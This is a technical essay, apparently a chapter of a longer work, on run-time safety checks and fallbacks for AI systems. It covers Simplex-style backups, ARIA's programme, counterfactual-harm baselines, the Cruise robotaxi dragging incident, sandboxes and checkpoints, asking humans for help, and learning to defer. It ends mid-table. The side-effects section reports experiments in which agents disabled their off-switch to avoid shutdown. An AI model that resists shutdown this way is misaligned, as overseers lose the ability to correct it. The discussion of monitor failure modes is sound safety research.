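The braking example assumed that the car knows how much road is clear. Suppose this distance comes from a posterior over what lies ahead. In fog, the calculation misses a stalled truck and puts the nearest obstacle at 80 metres. The decision module allows the car to hold its speed of 20 m/s, because that requires only 50 metres of clear road. When the truck is 30 metres away, a diagnostic fails and the baseline controller brakes. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the truck at 10 m/s.

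The diagnostic correctly rejected the posterior, and the brakes worked as designed. But the baseline controller's certificate came from that same posterior, so it can't be trusted either.

Black-Box Simplex makes a missed deadline harmless, but it doesn't protect against an inference failure that the checks miss, because the stored plan helps only if the posterior was sound when the plan passed. If a Markov chain first gets stuck during the current step, the previous plan is still good. If the chain got stuck ten steps ago and passed every check, every plan since then may be unsound.

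The self-driving car example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raises the same difficulty. To bring the car to a safe state, the backup controller has to know where the car can stop and what is around it. If the controller gets this information from the world model whose failure triggered the handover, it may choose an occupied spot.

The risk of a silent failure also accumulates over time. If each accepted plan has a probability of at most β of being unsound, the chance that at least one of n such plans is unsound is at most nβ. A car that decides every half second makes 7,200 decisions an hour. To keep that chance below 1% per hour, β has to be about 1.4 in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take more than two million test decisions without a silent failure.

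This calculation is pessimistic, because an unsound plan often does no harm if a sound one replaces it half a second later. But errors in successive posteriors tend to have the same cause, so in the fog the replacement would be wrong too.

### ARIA's plans

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted the idea for AI in its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), lists run-time verification as one route to a certified system and describes Black-Box Simplex in a footnote. Before every action, a verifier must certify that a backup controller will still very likely be able to return the system to a safe region. If certification fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, since the verifier already certified it at the previous step. The backup is designed only to be verifiably safe.

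Dalrymple adds that an inductive proof can certify such a system. In Mehmood and colleagues' proof, every plan is certain to be safe, so the conclusion holds for any number of steps. But if each plan is only "very likely" to be safe, the possible errors add up, as in the calculation for the car, and the guarantee weakens the longer the system runs.

The thesis also proposes monitors that compare incoming data with the mathematical model to detect when the real environment differs from it. The circularity is hard to avoid here because an alarm is evidence that the model is wrong, and the proof that the backup is safe may depend on the same part of the model.

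In a later revision that year, Dalrymple partly addressed this by asking for a backup policy that gives up some performance for stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations. But he also allowed weaker verifiers, including some whose estimates become correct only with unlimited computation, provided they include an adversarial search for bad cases. He asked for guarantees over a finite period, whereas Black-Box Simplex requires plans that are safe forever. If a backup plan is certified for only ten seconds and no new plan passes within that time, the guarantee expires.

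Under its new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme moves £18 million from training machine-learning models to mathematical and software tools, and cancels the strand that was to develop the verifiers and backup policies. The first applications are in cybersecurity. The thesis no longer names Black-Box Simplex, but it keeps the basic structure as one option for physical systems: a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate covering all three. It also keeps the monitors that compare observations with the model.

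### Separate grounds for the backup

To avoid the circularity, the backup's certificate has to rest on weaker assumptions than the posterior does, and engineers have to justify them separately. For the car, they might look like this:

| What the certificate needs | Source that may fail with the posterior | Separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Clear distance | Posterior over objects on the road | Distance that a radar has confirmed empty, with everything beyond it treated as blocked |
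| Deceleration | Learned estimate of the road's grip | Lowest value from brake tests in bad conditions |
| Reaction time | Typical running time of the check | Hardware timer |

These assumptions are weaker because they require less to be true of the world. The certificate doesn't depend on what is in the fog if it treats the edge of the fog as a wall. Similarly, Mehmood and colleagues' definition requires a plan to be safe for every disturbance within stated limits. The probability of each disturbance doesn't matter, but someone still has to show that the limits are right.

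Weaker assumptions also make the system slower. If engineers can justify a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the car needs 77 metres instead of 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the radar has confirmed only 50 metres, the car has to slow to 15.9 m/s, even on a dry road where the posterior is sound. The posterior can still make the car drive more slowly than this limit, for example near a school, but it can't raise the limit.

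Separate sources can still fail together. Heavy rain might blind a camera and also weaken a radar's signal, and a single power failure could disable both. In a chemical plant, a spring-loaded relief valve is a more independent backup because it opens at a set pressure whatever the software has computed. Its certificate depends on the spring and on regular inspections, which have little to do with whether a Markov chain has converged.

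Some robots lack a simple backup of this kind because their only model of the world is a neural network that predicts what their cameras will see. Junwon Seo, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy address this case in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). They measure how uncertain the network is about its predictions and use conformal prediction, a relative of conformal risk control, to set a limit above which a situation counts as unfamiliar. They then add this uncertainty to the description of the robot's state and calculate the states from which the robot can avoid both known hazards and unfamiliar situations.

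The backup therefore takes over while the robot is still in familiar territory, where the model it relies on is more likely to be right. The car would brake while it can still stop before the fog. A rejection rule that waits until the posterior has failed can't do this, because by then the car may be in the fog.

This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because the recoverable states and the measure of uncertainty both still come from the learned model. If the network makes a wrong prediction about a new kind of hazard and its uncertainty is low, the backup won't take over. The conformal limit gives no guarantee for hazards unlike those in the calibration data.

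## Is there a safe default when the actions are open-ended?

Designers of a car's backup controller know roughly what the car will be doing when the controller takes over, so they can usually make braking the default. Designers of an AI agent that writes software, sends email and operates machinery know much less about what the agent will be doing when a check rejects its next step, and a default that is harmless in one task can do damage in another.

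A default is safe by construction if following it from any state the system can reach, including one where a task is half-finished, keeps the system within its safety specification under every model in a stated class. The default doesn't rely on a posterior to pick out the right model, so a failed inference can't make it unsafe if the true model is in the class. A weaker version allows a small probability of failure under each model.

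### Why no single action is always safe

An AI system that runs a chemical reactor might open a feed valve to add a reactive chemical, which starts to heat up, and then open a water valve to slow the reaction. Before the first step, the tank is empty, and a technician may be inside cleaning it. Between the two steps, the tank contains the chemical but no water.

| Default | Before the feed valve opens | Halfway through |
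|---|---|---|
| Stop sending commands | Safe | The tank overheats |
| Close the feed valve | Safe, as it is already closed | The chemical already inside overheats |
| Open the water valve | The water may drown the technician | Safe |

A default that depends on the state can still work. The system could open the water valve if the feed valve has opened, and otherwise do nothing. But it has to detect whether the feed valve has opened. If the feed valve's position sensor has failed, none of these three actions is safe in both situations.

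In general, no default is guaranteed to be safe by design if two situations look the same to the system and no single action is safe in both. Failed inference makes this more likely, because it often leaves the system unable to tell situations apart.

Engineers can avoid the problem by changing which states the system can reach. A mechanical lock that holds the water valve shut while the tank's hatch is open makes "open the water valve" safe in both situations. For an agent with open-ended actions, nobody can list the reachable states, and the class of models would have to cover how other people and programs react. Nobody can therefore prove that a default is safe in every state until someone restricts what the agent can do.

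### Five candidates

Doing nothing is safe if the situation would stay within the specification without input from the system. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) defines this null action as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. It also gives the counterexample of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. What counts as "nothing" can also be a design decision. For example, engineers usually choose fuel valves that spring shut when the signal fails and cooling-water valves that spring open.

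Refusing to answer is safe if the person asking will come to no harm without the answer. It is not safe when someone has just taken two medicines and asks whether the combination is dangerous, because a refusal may delay treatment. A refusal can also reveal a secret. If a system confirms that nine employees are not on a confidential layoff list but refuses to answer about the tenth, people can infer that the tenth is on it. To prevent this, the decision to refuse must not depend on the secret.

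Stopping is safe if the stopped state is safe and the system can reach it safely. A car that stops on a railway crossing is still in danger and has to move again. Software can also stop in an unsafe state. A program that moves £100 between accounts may subtract it from one before adding it to the other, and if it stops between those steps, the £100 is missing from both accounts.

Undoing an action is safe if all its effects can be reversed and nobody has since relied on the result. For example, restoring a shop's database to its state at nine o'clock removes an agent's mistake, but it also deletes every order customers have placed since then.

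Returning to the last approved plan is safe if the reasons for approving it still hold. In Black-Box Simplex they do, because the decision module certified the stored plan for exactly the states in which the system might use it. Human approval rarely comes with such a certificate. For example, a manager may approve deleting a folder of old files, and a colleague may save new work there before the agent deletes it.

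### Harm that would not have happened otherwise

Dalrymple's first thesis for ARIA includes an example of a specification that treats doing nothing as the standard of safety. In words, it requires

P(someone is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI did nothing) < 0.0001

The world model takes a controller and one setting of everything unknown, such as the weather and the condition of every valve, and returns what happens. Evaluating the formula means running the model twice with the same unknowns, once with the AI in control and once with a controller called DoNothing. A harm counts only if it occurs with the AI and not with DoNothing. Ammann's May 2026 thesis still gives a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example specification.

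If the AI never acts, both runs are identical, so the probability is zero under every world model. Never acting is therefore safe by the formula's definition of harm.

Stopping midway is different, because the comparison is still with never having started. Suppose the reactor has a 0.00005 chance of injuring someone if the AI completes the procedure, and a 0.2 chance if it stops after adding the chemical. No one would be hurt if it had done nothing. If a rejection rule stops the procedure midway with probability r, the probability that counts is

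(1 − r) × 0.00005 + r × 0.2

This is below 0.0001 only if r is less than about one in 4,000. A rule that rejects 1% of sound calculations at this point would raise the probability to 0.002, which is 20 times the limit. A designer therefore has to evaluate the formula for the whole system, including its rejection rule and fallback, because the AI's intended plan alone would give 0.00005, which is within the limit.

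Restarting the comparison at each step would also be a mistake. If DoNothing begins from the half-finished state, stopping there is the same as DoNothing and so counts as harmless, even though the AI's earlier actions created a 0.2 chance of injury.

Even for a single decision, the probability in the formula can be impossible to determine from data. Suppose 3% of patients have a bad reaction under existing care and 1% do when an AI system chooses the dose. If all the patients in the 1% would also have reacted badly under existing care, the AI harms nobody. If none of them would have, the probability of harm is 1%, or 100 times the limit. A trial can't distinguish these cases, because each patient receives only one kind of care. The probability has to be estimated using a causal model, which may be wrong.

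The comparison is still worth keeping. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened must violate basic intuitions in some scenarios. They also prove that standard learning algorithms that can't reason about alternatives will follow harmful policies after certain changes in their environment.

### Which "nothing"?

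DoNothing assumes that the AI is present but idle. Suppose a hospital replaces its night nurse with an AI monitor, which then fails to raise an alarm. The monitor has done no harm compared with an idle monitor, but it has done harm compared with having no monitor, because the nurse would have been there and noticed the problem.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a world without the AI as their baseline. They imagine that the AI's start signal has a tiny chance of being blocked, and compare the futures in which it does and doesn't arrive. These futures are hard to compare because any action or inaction eventually changes almost everything. In their example, an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter might tip a close election. They propose describing the world by millions or even billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure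 in Dhaka, and penalising the AI only when it could have predicted a change in the probabilities of their values.

Work on side effects has tested other baselines in small simulated worlds. The agent loses more reward the further the world moves from the baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can make the agent behave strangely.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes that have nothing to do with it |
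| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent cancels out the good it has done |
| The world if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent pays nothing for harm that skipping would also have caused |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems with conveyor belts. In one test, a belt carried sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walked to a goal. With the starting state as the baseline, several penalties led the agent to take the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would have broken at the end of a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent lost reward for as long as the vase stayed intact. Under several penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back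 on the belt. A fallback that tried to restore the world to what it would have been without the agent would also put the vase back.

Skipping only the last action avoids both problems. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use this baseline in a method called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and calculate how much each action would change its ability to achieve them:

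penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, nothing)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, nothing)| + …

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward for goal i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting slightly less. If a is "nothing", every term in the penalty is zero. As with DoNothing, inaction is unpenalized by definition, even when it lets a car run off a winding road.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies this method to overseeing AI systems and replaces "nothing" with a baseline action that the designer chooses. This is more flexible, but the baseline action still has zero penalty even if it is unsafe.

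Turner and colleagues penalize increases in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as decreases. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. Avoiding shutdown would leave it more able to pursue every goal, so a penalty on decreases alone wouldn't discourage it from hiding from its operators. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues that used the never-acted baseline, agents with a penalty on decreases disabled their off-switch, while agents with a penalty on all changes mostly didn't. The same incentive could arise with any fallback that an agent can predict and that stops it from reaching its goal.

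Comparing outcomes over a single step can also miss delayed harm. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent will be shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. It earns 1 for each step it stays on, and each later step counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and being shut down is about 250. The simplest version of their method failed this test.

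Both groups deal with delayed harm by looking further ahead. They consider what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing from the start. In the reactor, this would immediately reveal the danger of opening the feed valve.

### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath. Its designers intended it to pull over after many kinds of collision.

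Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies the pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software identifies a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
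| 5.8 | Wheel slip causes the software to begin slowing the taxi |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company dealt with regulators afterwards. In its report, published by Cruise (2024), the firm states that the taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet. It also quotes California's Department of Motor Vehicles as saying that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman says the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the wheel slip hadn't cut the manoeuvre short.

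According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's fallback after a collision was either to pull over or to stay still, depending on factors such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case it mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over when it should have stayed still. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software had failed to detect where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

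The fallback therefore relied on the same faulty model of the car's surroundings that had contributed to the emergency. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, so evidence of a problem was available. Koopman argues that the software should at least have waited for a remote operator's permission to move, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian, probably hit her and then lost track of her.

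The car industry calls the state that the taxi was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that this is only a stable stopped condition, and nothing guarantees that its risk is minimal. Mehmood and colleagues also give steering to the side of the road and stopping as an example of a safe plan. It is safe if the space around and under the car is clear, but the taxi's software was wrong about that.

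Staying still is also risky, especially in traffic. Suppose another vehicle has a 0.001 chance of hitting the stationary taxi before help arrives, and that such a collision would be as bad as dragging someone. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.001. A system probably could not be that confident less than two seconds after hitting something it had recently identified as a pedestrian.

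Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that the updated software would have kept the car still. According to NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, a vehicle that moves after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Ordinary testing would be slow to find such a flaw. By the 3/n rule, it takes 30 million miles without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million miles.

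### Allow only actions that leave an exit

A system doesn't need a single default that works everywhere if every state it enters has some safe default. It therefore accepts an action only if, under every model in the class, the action leads to states with a certified exit, meaning a default already proved safe from that state. This generalizes the Simplex rule, and the same induction proof works for exits other than braking.

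For the reactor, the designer could use staged commitment, which divides an irreversible step into parts small enough to abandon. Suppose the full amount of chemical would heat the tank by 200 °C without water, and the tank can withstand a rise of 30 °C. The system could add a tenth at a time and let the tank cool between doses. This takes longer because it adds nine waits, but each dose raises the temperature by at most 20 °C, so doing nothing is safe at every stage. The certificate depends on the heat released per litre, which a laboratory can measure, and on a thermometer that blocks the next dose while the tank is warm.

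Changing an action slightly may also keep a safe fallback available. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of run-time checks for robots, lists modifying an action as a possible decision, along with authorising it, blocking it, falling back and escalating to a person. In its example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 metres to stop, including the distance it travels while reacting and a 0.2-metre margin, but only 0.8 metres are reliably clear. Under the same assumptions, the robot could continue at 1.04 m/s and still be able to stop within the clear distance.

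### Exits in software

For decades, databases have given programs a certified way to stop partway through a task. A program can group several changes into a transaction, and the database applies either all of them or none. If a transaction moves £100 between two accounts and the program crashes after subtracting the money from the first, the database restores the original balance. Stopping is therefore safe by construction until the program commits the transaction, at least if the specification is that no money goes missing and the class of models includes such crashes.

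Even a procedure designed for safe cancellation can have a stage where stopping isn't safe. In two-phase commit, the standard method for a transfer between two banks' databases, each database first guarantees that it can complete its part, then waits for a coordinator's final order. If the coordinator crashes in between, a database that has given its guarantee can neither complete nor cancel the transfer alone, because the other may already have been ordered to do the opposite.

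For AI agents, a more general exit is to work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the files and programs the agent needs, and then throw the copy away. The agent can delete, overwrite and break things there. This works only if nothing gets out of the sandbox, and even an agent whose only outside access is web search can leak a password by typing it into a query.

The isolation software also has to work. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness, as an example of software that held up under sustained attack by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Such proofs have historically become much harder as systems grow, and her programme aims to use AI to make them easier to produce.

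Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a system's state, allow an agent to work on the real system and go back if something goes wrong. They are a reliable exit under these conditions:

- The checkpoint covers everything the agent can change.
- The agent can't alter or delete it.
- Someone notices the problem before the checkpoint expires.
- Nobody else has done work that restoring it would erase.

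These conditions are easy to miss. When Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, its coding agent, in September 2025, it said they covered the agent's own edits but not changes made by commands it ran, so restoring a checkpoint would not have brought back a file the agent had deleted with a command. Anthropic also recommended using version control, which keeps a history of every saved change.

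By 2026, coding agents commonly combined these methods. The agent works and runs tests on a separate branch of the code, often in a sandbox with limited network access. A person or another program reviews the changes before they are merged into the main version. Ammann's programme is planning something similar for mathematical models and proofs. Many agents would try approaches on their own copies and undo those that fail, and the shared database could reject any change without a valid proof.

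This arrangement also reduces the number of decisions that have to be right. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and a run-time check of each step has an independent 0.0005 chance of silent failure. The chance of at least one silent failure is 39%. If the steps happen in a secure sandbox and only the final result needs a check, only that check can fail silently. The result of 1,000 steps is harder to check than a single step, but the final check would have to be nearly 800 times as likely to fail silently as a single-step check before the two arrangements were equally risky.

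The final change can often go out in stages too. An agent that has to update 10,000 computers can update 100 of them, wait a day and continue only if they still work. A fault that appears within a day then affects 100 computers, though one that takes a week to appear will still reach all of them.

An exit limits how long damage lasts, but even a fully reversible action may cause irreversible harm before the agent reverses it. If an agent takes a hospital's records offline for an hour, it can restore every file afterwards, but a patient may already have received the wrong drug. The certificate therefore has to cover the time it takes to use the exit as well as the final state.

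### Actions without an exit

An agent can't undo some actions because other people already have or know the result. Disclosure is the clearest case. If an agent reveals a password, the owner can change it, but nobody can make a medical diagnosis secret again. A sandbox helps only until the agent's output leaves it, and an agent that answers questions has to send its output to people outside.

A bank can often reverse a card payment, but usually not a cryptocurrency transfer. A refund is a second action that compensates for the first, and it can fail if the recipient no longer has the money. When an action can't be undone, a designer can still limit the loss. An agent with a spending limit of £200 a day can lose at most £6,000 in 30 days, even if every other check fails and nobody notices.

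Persuasion is much harder to limit in this way. If an agent's message misleads 10,000 people and a correction reaches 6,000 of them, the other 4,000 remain misled, and some of the 6,000 may not believe the correction. There may also be no clear moment to apply the check, because a long conversation can change someone's mind through many remarks that are each harmless. Holding a message for ten minutes before sending it leaves time to cancel it, but provides no way to undo its effect once someone has read it.

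Forbidding every irreversible action would rule out a lot of useful work. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. If it must always be able to restore the starting state, it can never break an egg, however valuable the omelette. The agent therefore has to be allowed some irreversible actions, and for those the fallback helps only if it is triggered before the agent acts. If the check misses an unsound posterior, the fallback can't undo the action.

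## Can the system ask a person instead?

An agent could hand the decision to a person before it takes an irreversible step, such as sending a message or making a payment. This fallback is safe only if the person answers in time and knows better than the system, and if nothing goes wrong during the wait.

In the sum for total harm, h is the fallback's harm rate in rejected cases. For a human fallback it has two parts. Let l be the share of answers that come too late, e the harm rate when the answer comes in time, and w the harm rate when it doesn't:

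h = (1 − l) × e + l × w

If e is 0.002, w is 0.05 and one answer in 100 is late, h is about 0.0025. If half the answers are late, h is 0.026, about ten times as high. An engineer who tests the arrangement on a quiet day, when few answers are late, will measure a value near the first figure.

The theoretical work on asking for help mostly concerns e, and generally assumes that l is zero.

### A pessimist with a mentor

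A system that learns only by trying things can't avoid irreversible mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two untried actions, where one leads to "Heaven" forever and the other to "Hell". The system can't tell from its experience which is which, but a mentor may know.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a posterior over models of the world. The agent collects the most probable models until their combined posterior probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 99%. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest.

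An agent that plans for the worst case would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor choose the action. To decide when to defer, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

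Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result. Take any event that has never happened, such as an explosion. The probability that the agent never causes the first one by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

Here w_E is the prior probability of a world model that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, this model fits the data exactly as well as the truth does, so no amount of data will rule it out. As long as it is among the models the agent considers, any policy about to cause the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose something else or defer. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, but a program must be able to recognise it within certain limits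 on time and memory.

If w_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. The agent then has to consider models that cover all but a hundred-millionth of the posterior. No sampler described so far could reliably do that, and Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only with very simple classes of models.

The mentor in this theorem chooses actions and doesn't review the agent's proposals. Reviewing is harder because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, someone whose own actions would never lead to disaster may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that would. The theorem doesn't cover a person who is asked to approve an agent's plan.

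### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, leave out rewards and have the system copy a demonstrator. The posterior is now over policies that the demonstrator might be following. At each step, the system takes the leading policies and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the system asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

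For example, one leading policy might brake with probability 0.9 and steer with probability 0.1, while another brakes with probability 0.6 and steers with probability 0.4. The system then brakes with probability 0.6, steers with probability 0.1 and asks a person with probability 0.3. As the leading policies come to agree, it asks less often.

If the demonstrator's true policy is among the leading ones, the system never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. The true policy stays among the leading ones for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true policy's prior probability and α controls how improbable a policy must be before the system ignores it.

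The limit on requests is weaker. With A possible actions, the cubes of the asking probabilities, summed over all time, come to at most

A × (24/w + 12)/α³

on average. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking has to fall, although the system may go on asking occasionally forever. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the safety guarantee is 99% and the sum is at most 4.8 × 10^15. It follows that the expected number of requests in T steps is at most about 170,000 × T^(2/3), which is less than T only after about 5 × 10^15 steps. A system that makes 10,000 decisions an hour would take 55 million years to get there.

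The same method needed far less help in a toy example, where the system chose the features of restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. The demonstrator might have been following any of 531,441 policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the system asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client wanted a restaurant in only three of every eight steps, so the system asked for help with about 4% of its real decisions.

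The true policy was one of the 531,441. Cohen and colleagues concede that in many settings no set of computable models will contain a real person's policy.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no Bayesian inference, so there is no posterior that could be unreliable. It relies instead on similarity between situations. If the mentor's action in one situation is reused in another, the added risk of catastrophe is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a fixed number.

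They prove that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches one, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The proof divides the range of situations into sections. Each section has its own safe action, and the other action is slightly risky. With 10,000 sections, a million decisions spread evenly over them, and L = 1, a wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. About half its guesses will be wrong, so it will make about 450,000 risky decisions. The chance of surviving them all is e^(−11.25), or about one in 77,000.

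This case is hopeless because the sections are unrelated. The outlook is much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the class to have either a finite VC dimension, with situations that don't cluster too tightly, or a finite Littlestone dimension. The second condition on the class is stricter, but it allows an adversary to choose the situations.

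Their algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action. It asks whenever it has no record of the mentor taking the predicted action in a similar situation. Unlike "knows what it knows" learning, it can give some wrong answers, but the similarity condition keeps the harm from each one small. As the number of decisions grows, both the share it asks about and the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor go to zero.

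Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where actions can permanently close off options. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts throughout, so if the agent gets permanently stuck in a bad state, the reward it loses as a result still counts against it. The agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor grows more slowly than time.

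The number of requests does too, but only just. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, requests over T decisions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out the constants gives these figures:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million decisions that need help | Decisions before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

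These are upper bounds, and the agent in the theorem starts with no data. The paper suggests that a set of earlier examples could considerably reduce the number of requests. It also says that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The four results make different assumptions:

| Work | About the mentor | About the world or similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor's policy is in a known set, and the mentor won't cause the event | The true world model has some prior probability |
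| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda | The demonstrator's policy is in a known set | The world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it |
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | The policy is fixed, comes from a learnable class and is almost always safe | Reusing an action nearby adds little risk |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | The policy is fixed and comes from a learnable class | Reusing an action nearby has similar consequences, and the agent can measure distances exactly |

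The requirement in the last row is hard to meet. Plaut and colleagues compare needing exact distances to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

None of the four papers guarantees that the agent will be safer than its mentor. All of them assume that the mentor responds every time the agent asks, however often that is.

### Deferring to an expert who makes mistakes

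Chow's rule has a fixed penalty for abstaining, as if the expert who receives the doubtful cases were equally reliable on all of them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) propose "learning to defer", which takes the expert's errors into account case by case. They prove that ordinary rejection is the special case where the expert's loss is constant. Their example is a program that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer even when its confidence is low.

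Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors cost the same. The program should defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right about this case as the program's leading answer is. The table compares this with a fixed cut-off of 80%, using invented figures:

| Case | Program right | Doctor right | Fixed cut-off | Learning to defer |
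|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 95% | 90% | Answer | Answer |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 70% | 60% | Defer | Answer |
| Case where the doctor can run more tests | 85% | 97% | Answer | Defer |

If the three kinds of case are equally common, the fixed cut-off gets 80% of them right and learning to defer gets 87%.

Mozannar and Sontag train such a program by adding "defer" to its possible answers. The training penalises a low score for the correct answer, and also a low score for "defer" on examples that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score for each answer becomes proportional to the probability that it is right, and the score for "defer" to the probability that the expert is right. For the second row of the table, the scores for melanoma, no melanoma and "defer" might be in the ratio 7 : 3 : 6, so the program answers "melanoma".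 Training both parts together also lets a small network concentrate on the cases that the expert finds difficult.

This method needs a record of the expert's past decisions. For a run-time check, those decisions must be about rejected cases, as with any estimate of h. Like Chow's rule, the method also relies on the program's probabilities, so it can't replace the diagnostics.

### Trials in breast screening

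Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which makes them a natural place to divide work between people and machines. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports these results:

| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 screens, without AI and with AI | Other results with AI |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI trial, Sweden | 5.1 and 6.1 | 44.3% less reading work, with false positives unchanged at 1.5% |
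| National programme, Denmark | 7.0 and 8.2 | 33.5% less reading work, with false positives down from 2.39% to 1.63% |
| PRAIM study, Germany (463,094 women) | 5.7 and 6.7 | Women recalled for more tests down from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000 |

In the Swedish trial, about 90% of the examinations were each read by one radiologist working with AI. If the rest had two readers, 100 examinations took about 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction, which is close to the reported figure. The AI's output determined how much human attention each examination got, but a person still looked at every one. The trial supports using AI to choose which examinations get a second reader, but it didn't test a system that acts alone on most cases and asks a person about the rest.

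*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of work published from 2015 to 2025, finds good support for using AI as a second reader but none for replacing the radiologist. Only one randomised trial had shown a higher detection rate, in one country and with one AI system.

Screening is also an easy case for deferral in one respect, because a mammogram doesn't change while it waits for a reader.

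### How many people does it take?

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions an hour and escalates 2% of them to a person. At three minutes each, those 200 requests create 600 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy ten people without a pause. Keeping ten people on duty day and night requires 42 employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for breaks or holidays.

Ten is still too few, because requests don't arrive evenly. Whenever there is a lull, someone is idle, and a team with no spare capacity can never make up the lost time, so the queue tends to grow without limit. Standard queueing formulas give the effect of adding people, if requests arrive independently and the time per request varies randomly around three minutes:

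| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, over all requests |
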